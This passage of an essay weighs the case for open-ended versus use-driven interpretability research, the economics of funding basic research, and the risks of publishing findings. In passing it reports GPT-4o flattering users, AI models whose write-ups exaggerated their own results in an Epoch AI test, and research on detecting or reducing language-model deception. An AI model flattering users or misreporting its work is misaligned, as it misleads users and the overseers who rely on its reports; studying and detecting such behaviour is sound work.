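David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory, replied to Nanda in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with the story of Galileo's telescope. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were selling spectacles that let people with poor eyesight read. In 1609 Galileo heard about a Dutch spyglass, built his own and improved it. He used it to show the Venetian senators ships too far away to see with the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter.

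The first version of the post presented Galileo as simply curious. A reader objected that Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun, so the story is now about curiosity with a scientific purpose.

The moons did turn out to be useful, though Bau doesn't mention it. Their eclipses can serve as a clock visible from anywhere on Earth, and later in the century French surveyors used them to work out longitudes and correct the map of France. That was an indirect return on Galileo's discovery, but the discovery itself depended on lenses that craftsmen had learned to make for spectacles.

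Potts, the Stanford linguist who listed improvements that came from interpretability, had defended the field more broadly that August. Potts compared people who consider analysis overrated in an engineering subject to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics, and argued that networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and can inspect every part.

Potts uses the way transformers keep track of word order to answer sceptics who cite the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The early method for tracking word order worked badly on very long texts, and more computation alone would not have fixed it. Researchers studied what the models were doing and found better methods, none of which required building in knowledge of language.

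Potts's argument is a good answer to the bitter lesson, but weaker evidence for interpretability as a field. Potts counts any close study of how networks behave as interpretability, including informal analysis by engineers. Under a definition that broad, nearly every improvement depends partly on interpretability.

Potts also warns against dismissing any field outright, since neural networks, number theory and reinforcement learning all once looked like dead ends or backwaters. These examples don't include any fields that turned out to be dead ends.

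Potts concedes a lot on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's internals. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term, while investing seriously in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. He wrote this shortly before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which is an imperfect example of the kind he was missing.

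### Usefulness as a standard

In several 2026 position papers, researchers tried to settle what the field should reward. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability work to be judged partly by whether it is "actionable", meaning that it leads people to do something outside interpretability that they would not have done otherwise. They grade work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well somebody has tested that action. An account of how a model stores facts might score low on both scales, while a method for correcting a false fact, with measurements of what else it changes, would score high.

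They blame incentives for the shortage of such work. A journal or conference may accept a paper for a new method with no application, while reviewers dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering. They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and ordinary training, not only with each other. In one of their examples of success, a robotics team identified which training demonstrations were hurting performance and got record results with 33% of the original data.

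Their evidence that the problem is widespread is weak. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who criticised them as not actionable enough. Counting submissions with only one critical reviewer makes the figure look high, but people who submit to a workshop with that name have probably tried harder than most to be useful. A more informative 2024 study by Marius Mosbach and colleagues found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas, and seldom credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

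Orgad and colleagues don't require every project to have an immediate use, and they call exploratory work imperative. They say they don't disagree with Bau, which is fair in principle, but they would disagree in practice if a conference had room for only one of two papers, one exploratory and one task-driven.

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* proposes a compromise based on Stokes's table. Researchers would choose practical problems, as pragmatists do, but try to understand them deeply enough to know where a solution will work and where it will fail. For example, a team that has built a lie detector would also find out which kinds of lie it misses, and why. This is a sensible aim for a single project, but it leaves open how much a funder should spend on questions with no foreseeable use, which is where the two sides differ most.

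*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, a 2025 post, makes a similar suggestion. It recommends problems that can't be stated in terms of inputs and outputs alone, because ordinary training is good at correcting what a model does when developers can recognise the right behaviour. It excludes using a trained probe as a black-box classifier, because that makes no use of human understanding. By this standard, some of the largest savings from interpretability tools, such as those from probes that screen for misuse, hardly count as interpretability.

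*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* makes a complaint close to that of Orgad's group, although its title sounds like support for Gao. It argues that people generate explanations and throw them away without acting on them. The "foundations" it calls for include clearer problems, better-defined goals for evaluation, and systems that feed explanations back into people's work.

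### When task scores replace understanding

Some researchers worry that judging interpretability research by task scores will stop the field from learning how models work. Methods that use a model's internals usually take more effort than prompting. If a team compares the two by task score, prompting will often do better, and the team will drop the internals project regardless of what they had learned from it.

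Suppose a team works out how a model decides whether it recognises a name. The team's own method reduces invented facts by 20%, while a short instruction to admit uncertainty reduces them by 30%. The instruction scores better on the task, but the team may have learned something that also holds for next year's model, where the instruction might not work.

An interpretability tool could also score well on a monitoring task and still mislead someone who read its output as an account of the model's thinking. Natural language autoencoders, for example, train one language model to describe another's activations in words. Their developers warn that the descriptions can include information that isn't in the activations, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which statement.

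*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that undisciplined pragmatism lets people claim success on easy proxies and avoid the harder question of whether their results generalise. Google DeepMind anticipates this problem with the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a badly chosen test but miss any competent liar.

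The team answers that a proxy task can itself measure understanding, as in the contest where researchers had to discover what a model had been secretly trained to do. That is a good design, although the team admits that some contestants could search the training data. Predictions are a more general solution. If the team in the example can predict which names will fool next year's model, it has shown that it understands something, even if the prompt still scores better.

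### Long shots and the size of the budget

Much of the dispute is about whether rare successes are large enough to make up for many failures. In a hypothetical example, two projects cost the same. A directed project has a 60% chance of a return of 1, an open-ended project has a 1% chance of a return of 100, and both otherwise return nothing. The open-ended project is the better choice on average because its expected return is 1, compared with 0.6 for the directed project.

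A team with the resources for 20 projects might still avoid open-ended research. If each project has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. With 200 projects, it is 87%.

| Number of projects | Average total return, directed | Average total return, open-ended | Chance of any open-ended success | Chance that open-ended returns less than directed |
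|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 20 | 18% | 82% |
| 200 | 120 | 200 | 87% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 3% |

If the small team has to produce something to keep its funding, it is right to prefer directed projects, because some of them are almost certain to succeed. It could also run 15 directed and five open-ended projects, which would raise its expected return from 12 to 14 and still almost certainly produce some successes. A large funder can wait for its results to approach the average, but even with 200 open-ended projects it would do worse than with directed ones about 40% of the time.

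A small team has less reason for caution if it cares only about the benefit to the world, because its projects are then part of everyone's portfolio and it doesn't matter which team succeeds. A funder that supports ten teams with 20 projects each has the good odds of the 200-project row, but each team faces the bad odds of the 20-project row. If the funder drops teams that show no results, all the teams will choose directed work.

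The example also affects how we should judge past bets. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the disappointing results of mechanistic interpretability "entirely foreseeable". He deserves some credit for leaving the field off a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, well before the results came in. But a long shot usually fails even when it is worth taking. If each project had a 1% chance of a huge return, twenty failures in a row would be unsurprising, so we could conclude little from them about whether the bet was a mistake.

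Hendrycks also complained that one approach had dominated for years because the community deferred too much to a few admired people. This criticism is more serious, because a large budget protects a funder only if the projects are different enough, and the figures in the table assume that projects succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all 200 depend on one idea, such as the claim that sparse autoencoders can find a model's real concepts. The idea has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 2% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each project still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 87% to 49%.

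I made up these numbers, and small changes to them reverse the conclusion. If the chance of an open-ended success is 0.5% instead of 1%, the average return falls to 0.5, which is worse than the directed project's. The same happens if half of the successes come too late to matter, which is why people who expect very powerful AI within a few years tend to favour directed work.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for neural networks, and doing so would be hard. A funder that saw no successes in 200 open-ended projects would learn little, because this would happen 13% of the time if each project had a 1% chance of success and 37% of the time if the chance were 0.5%. The comparison of basic and applied NIH grants can't show whether basic research produces more of the rare, very large successes, because it counted patents, which gives a trivial patent the same weight as a great one.

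Interpretability teams could collect better evidence by recording the ideas they drop. If other people later made some of those ideas work, the teams could make a first estimate of how often they drop something valuable because of a two-week limit.

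## Funding, and the worry that returns speed up AI

Somebody has to fund the open-ended projects that fail as well as the few that succeed. Economists have argued since 1959 that companies will fund too few of these projects, and that governments or charities should make up the difference. Some AI safety researchers worry instead that the practical returns from research on how networks work will help companies build more powerful AI before anyone can control it.

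### The case for public money

In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), the economist Richard Nelson argued that companies will turn down some basic research that is worth doing for society as a whole. A company compares the cost of research with what it expects to earn from the results. Basic research can turn out to be useful almost anywhere, so much of the gain is likely to go to others.

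Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why a free market does too little research. First, research is risky, and companies can't easily insure against failure, because a researcher who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. Second, a company can't charge everyone who benefits. If it discovers that a metal resists heat, other people may be prompted to test related metals, and no workable patent law could make all of them pay. Selling the information is also difficult, because a buyer can't tell what it is worth until she has seen it, and by then she has it for free. Third, any number of people can use a finding without using it up, so a price high enough to reward the company will stop some people from using it.

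Arrow expected the shortfall to be greater for basic research, whose results are mainly useful for doing more research. Suppose five companies each train large models, and a theorist could find a rule that would save each of them $10 million before the rule went out of date. The research would cost $30 million. The rule would be worth $50 million to the five companies together but only $10 million to any one of them, so none of them would pay for the research alone. If one company did all the training, it would save the full $50 million and would pay for the research.

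Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't have to make a profit, should finance research. To decide how much to spend, he could only suggest estimating past returns and raising or lowering spending accordingly, and he called the difficulties of even that calculation formidable. He also thought funders should start with a wide variety of projects and drop the less promising ones as information comes in, which requires the projects to share their results freely.

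Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, later argued that science doesn't need government money, partly because technology so often comes before the science that explains it. Nelson replied in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that computer science obviously came after computers, but that university research in such fields still helps industry, as its researchers intend. The case for public funding therefore doesn't depend on the linear model, which matters for neural networks because the engineering usually came before the theory.

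In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson stood by most of his 1959 paper. When he wrote it, he still half believed that basic researchers took little interest in practical uses, but studying the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Labs had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and this led Shockley to the theoretical work that won him a Nobel Prize. Nelson also came to think that pointing out market failures doesn't explain why universities do so much basic research, or how they do it well. He still opposed patents on basic findings, because technology advances fastest when many people try competing ideas, and a patent holder can shut most of them out.

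### Why companies pay for some of it anyway

In the late 1960s AT&T's Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. That is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Arrow, although AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephones and so resembled the single company in the example above.

*Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, gives several answers, according to AcaWiki's summary. Well-established firms can wait a long time for a return. Some basic discoveries are accidents, as when Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the radiation left over from the Big Bang while tracking down unexplained noise in a Bell Labs antenna. Researchers may also have different goals from their employers. A firm may need to take part in a research community to keep up with it, and where the government is the main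 customer, basic research can show that the firm is competent.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) developed the point about keeping up in *Absorptive Capacity*, their term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and make money from it. This ability depends on what the firm's people already know. A firm may therefore do basic research less for the results than for the background knowledge, which lets it exploit other people's discoveries quickly or catch up when a competitor makes a major advance.

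Nelson predicted that firms with many product lines would do the most basic research, because they were the most likely to be able to use a surprising result. Cohen and Levinthal instead expected a firm to do more basic research as its technology came to depend more closely on science, as in pharmaceuticals, even if it sold few products.

They tested some of their ideas on data from up to 1,719 business units. Arrow's argument implies that firms will spend less on research if their findings leak easily to competitors. But leaks also give a firm more to learn from others, and so more reason to build its ability to learn. In two of the four industries they examined separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research and development where findings leaked more easily. The data covered all research and development, so the results don't show that the extra money went to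 basic research.

Companies can also buy what they need from others. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that basic and applied research fell from 28% of American corporate research and development in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015, with development making up the rest. It suggests that universities first made corporate laboratories possible by training scientists to work in them, then weakened those laboratories by producing start-ups whose inventions large firms could use instead. In the paper's model, a large firm may rely too much on start-ups because it can profit from an invention even when several start-ups have produced similar ones.

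### What this means for AI companies

The theory behind μP fits Nelson and Arrow's account well. Radford Neal studied infinitely wide networks at the University of Toronto, and Arthur Jacot and Clément Hongler worked out the tangent kernel at EPFL in Switzerland. No company had an obvious reason to pay for either line of work, since nobody knew what the results would be good for. Microsoft paid for the last step and released the software, and other AI companies used the method without paying for the research.

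Absorptive capacity helps to explain why AI companies employ theorists. Several extensions of μP differ on how to handle depth and weight decay, and an engineer who has never worked on the theory would struggle to choose between them. Taking part in the research also gives a company early access to results. OpenAI's researchers helped to write the μP tuning paper, so the company knew about the method before it was published.

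AI companies also have larger training budgets than most firms, so they can more easily pay for research they can't keep to themselves. A company that spends $5 billion on training can recover the cost of a $30 million research project by saving 0.6%, even if every competitor copies the result. We should therefore expect these companies to fund research that lowers the cost of large models. They have less reason to fund work that mainly benefits the public, such as a method that lets outsiders check models for deception.

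Interpretability can serve both safety and commercial purposes. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for it mainly on grounds of safety in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, but he also says the company will use it to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations for decisions. American law, for instance, requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions. Amodei tells competitors who dislike Anthropic's plan to invest in interpretability too. Published safety audits may also reassure customers and regulators, much as Rosenberg thought basic research could impress government buyers. It is hard to separate the wish to reassure people from a real concern about safety.

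### Who paid in 2025 and 2026

The Simons Foundation, a private charity for mathematics and basic science, is funding deep learning theory without aiming for a product. Its Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation receives up to $2 million a year, including overheads, for four years, and may be funded for another three. According to EPFL, it was due to start in September 2025. Its 17 lead researchers include Yann LeCun, who had found Rahimi's talk of alchemy insulting. If they split the money equally, each gets at most about $118,000 a year, roughly the cost of one junior researcher.

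Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, invited proposals in 2026 for a trial programme in interpretability. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects of one to three years that detect or reduce deception by language models. It wants methods that outperform those with no access to a model's weights, a test that sparse autoencoders often failed. It won't fund work on how to train sparse autoencoders unless the researchers also test whether the result helps with monitoring or steering. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* says the wider programme supports basic and applied research, but this call is for applied or use-inspired work.

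In a separate call on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $1 million and larger ones of $1 million to $5 million or more. It was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger grants, and warned that applicants would do badly if they didn't say what people would learn if the project failed.

Governments have paid for some of this work too, often with partners. In 2020 the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation began funding two collaborations on the theory of deep learning, with about $10 million each over five years. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose topics include learning theory and interpretability. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences.

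Private investors have put in much larger sums. Goodfire, which used probes to reduce made-up claims, announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion from investors including Eric Schmidt. That is almost 19 times the maximum the Simons collaboration can receive in its first four years, though Goodfire can spend the money on engineers, computing and sales as well as research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have interpretability teams, but they don't publish the teams' budgets.

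Judging by these figures, interpretability research aimed at practical uses now gets far more money than theory with no use in mind, roughly as Arrow would have predicted. This suggests that an extra million dollars would make a bigger difference to theory, though it doesn't show that the money would be better spent there.

### The cost of waiting

Returns from basic research can take a long time, and in a fast-moving field a finding may become obsolete before anyone uses it. If the chance of that is p each year, the share of a finding's expected value that survives for t years is

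(1 − p)^t

Suppose p is 15%. A return seven years away keeps about a third of its value, and one 20 years away keeps only 4%. The later return would have to be more than eight times as large to be worth the same.

| Yearly chance of becoming obsolete | Return after 2 years | After 7 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| 15% | 72% | 32% | 4% |
| 30% | 49% | 8% | Under 0.1% |

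These rates are invented, and they matter a great deal. Uncertainty about the rate also favours patience. If the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, the average is still 15%, but the expected share left after 20 years is 18% instead of 4%. Most of that 18% comes from the chance that the finding is durable.

Mathematical results often stay useful for a long time. On the 15% assumption, Neal's result on infinitely wide networks would have had less than a 2% chance of still being useful 25 years later, but it went on to contribute to μP. A theorem about sums of many random terms applies to wide networks of almost any architecture. By contrast, a study of how one model recalls facts may lose most of its value when the next model comes out.

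Delays in machine learning also seem to be shorter than the six to 20 years that economists found by following patent citations. The μP tuning method came four years after the tangent kernel, and H3 and Muon came within a year of the findings they drew on. If value falls by 15% a year, about half of it is left after a four-year delay. But these examples leave out theory that nobody has found a use for yet.

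Safety research may also have a deadline. In 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way of diagnosing problems in advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China partly so that democratic countries could spend a year or two of their lead on catching up in interpretability. With a deadline, even a short delay could matter a great deal. A method for detecting deception could lose most of its value if it arrived a month after an AI system that could do serious damage, instead of a month before.

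### AI agents as researchers

All of these estimates assume that people do the research. If AI agents can do it faster, delays will shrink, and a funder might do better to wait until the same work costs less.

AI agents already do well when they can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents do alignment research at Anthropic. In small open models, the agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

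AI models have done worse at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups exaggerated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

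Prime Intellect's experiment with the training speedrun supported the same conclusion. If this pattern lasts, agents will make task-driven research cheap before open-ended research. A funder could then leave some measurable problems to agents and pay people to look for questions that nobody has turned into a task. But it would be unwise to plan on the pattern lasting for long, because the models in these tests are only months old and improving quickly.

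Waiting for agents to make research cheaper may not help, because the same agents would also speed up AI development and could bring the deadline for safety work forward by as much as they speed up that work. People who understand the field would also have to check what the agents report.

### When publishing does harm

Arrow thought it was good for society that findings spread to people who hadn't paid for them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees this as a danger with AI. In 2023 he wrote that he still supported interpretability research but didn't think researchers should do all of it in the open indefinitely. He guessed that the field wasn't yet close to findings that would make AI much more capable. But if the field ever learns enough to make a real difference to safety, he expects it to find major improvements in capability first, and thinks researchers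 will have to start keeping results private before then. He would like people at different organisations to share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to build more powerful AI.

Soares admitted that secrecy would slow research, and thought it more urgent to stop people from publishing work directly meant to make AI more capable. Others went further, including one researcher who praised Anthropic's early work on how transformers operate but thought that publishing it had probably done harm, citing Hyena as an example. On this view, people trying to improve models will usually be the first to exploit a new finding, because they far outnumber those trying to understand models and their task is easier.

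People at Soares's institute have long compared the problem to aiming a rocket. In a 2018 dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a world in which engineers want to reach the Moon but nobody has discovered calculus or the law of gravity. The engineers build powerful rockets and plan to point the nose at the Moon. A few mathematicians instead study how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle the Earth forever. Their work seems useless, but they do it because they think nobody can aim a rocket while confused about such things.

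The analogy supports basic research on AI, but it also illustrates Soares's worry. Someone who understood orbits could aim the rocket, but also plan a route that carries a heavier load on the same fuel. Critics of interpretability add that seeing where a machine is going is of little use without a way to steer it.

### Criteria for publishing

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan, who doubted that interpretability deserved much credit for H3 and Hyena, proposed in 2023 that researchers decide case by case how widely to share a finding. Their main criterion is how much the finding would help safety compared with how much it would help people make AI more capable. They recommended publishing widely if the effect on capabilities is likely to be small, and otherwise showing the work to a few trusted people and organisations first.

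Suppose that reliable checks for deception are eight years away and dangerously powerful AI is five years away, leaving a gap of 36 months. If publishing a finding brings the checks forward by six months and the AI by one, the gap shrinks to 31 months. If it brings the checks forward by one month and the AI by six, the gap grows to 41 months. Nobody can predict these effects to within a few months, so the criterion works best for findings that would clearly shrink or clearly widen the gap.

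Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that a few decisions will account for most of the harm or benefit. A team that has published five minor results without bad consequences has learned little about what a major one would do. Researchers also have to consider whether somebody else would soon publish the same finding, which seems likely for most discoveries about architectures.

Several people disagreed about how much this worry matters. Richard Ngo thought that publishing nearly all mechanistic interpretability was plainly good and that the AI safety community had much bigger problems. Stephen Casper said that techniques for making a network easier to interpret often make it less capable, and that researchers should publish those more readily. He thought it is often better not to do a project that is too risky to publish. Neel Nanda likewise cared more about which projects researchers choose than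 about what they do with the results. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for a field that needs to grow, and told newcomers to worry less because a first project is very unlikely to advance AI by accident.

The record so far gives some support to these replies. Hobbhahn and Chan found that interpretability was responsible for very few gains in capability, and that most gains had come from high-level ideas and trial and error. Even the recall tests inspired by induction heads probably saved engineers only a little time. But this evidence is limited, because the field may have done little harm only because it has had little effect of any kind. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that better tools would probably help both safety and capability more. If so, the research could start to do harm as it becomes more successful.

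The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq made the strongest version of this argument. He thought that to be sure a model isn't deceiving anyone, people might need to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, with no training. Somebody who could do that could probably also design much better models than engineers have found by guesswork. On this view, people can't gain the understanding that safety requires without also learning how to make AI more powerful.

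That may be true of complete understanding, but many useful tools, such as misuse probes, require much less understanding. A company that studied such a probe, or the directions that researchers subtracted in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model. Research that explains why one design works better than another, or what limits training, carries a greater risk.

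### Choices for a funder concerned with safety

Such a funder can't treat every engineering return as a benefit. A method that makes training 10% cheaper is a gain for an AI company, but a funder who wants more time for safety research may count it as a loss. On that view, μP and Muon are among the worst results theory could produce, although they are among its best by ordinary engineering standards. A funder who mainly wants cheaper AI for medicine or education would also rank them among the best.

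If Soares is right, the funder should avoid research on more efficient training and architectures, ask applicants how engineers might use their results, and pay for a secure way to share sensitive results. But a small trusted network would train fewer people and shut out most university researchers, including those who might find mistakes. It would also weaken Arrow's case for public money, which depends on everyone being able to use the results.

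If Soares's critics are right, secrecy would mostly slow down safety researchers, while engineers would keep making progress by trial and error. In that case, the funder should pay for open research, choose projects for their likely benefit to safety, and accept that some findings will help AI companies.

The trial programme at Schmidt Sciences is one possible compromise. It excludes work on bringing out a model's hidden capabilities or making its reasoning more accurate, unless the researchers also study deception. The call for proposals doesn't give faster AI progress as the reason, but the rule still steers money away from some of the riskier projects and leaves grantees free to publish.

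Arrow's argument supports a similar choice for a different reason. AI companies will pay for findings that cut their costs, so a charity that funds the same work may only replace their money. Its grants are more likely to make a difference where no company can expect to profit, for instance in developing tests that let outsiders find hidden faults in a model. Such research is also less likely to speed up AI, though it will have some effect, because businesses will use a model more widely once they have better reasons to trust it.
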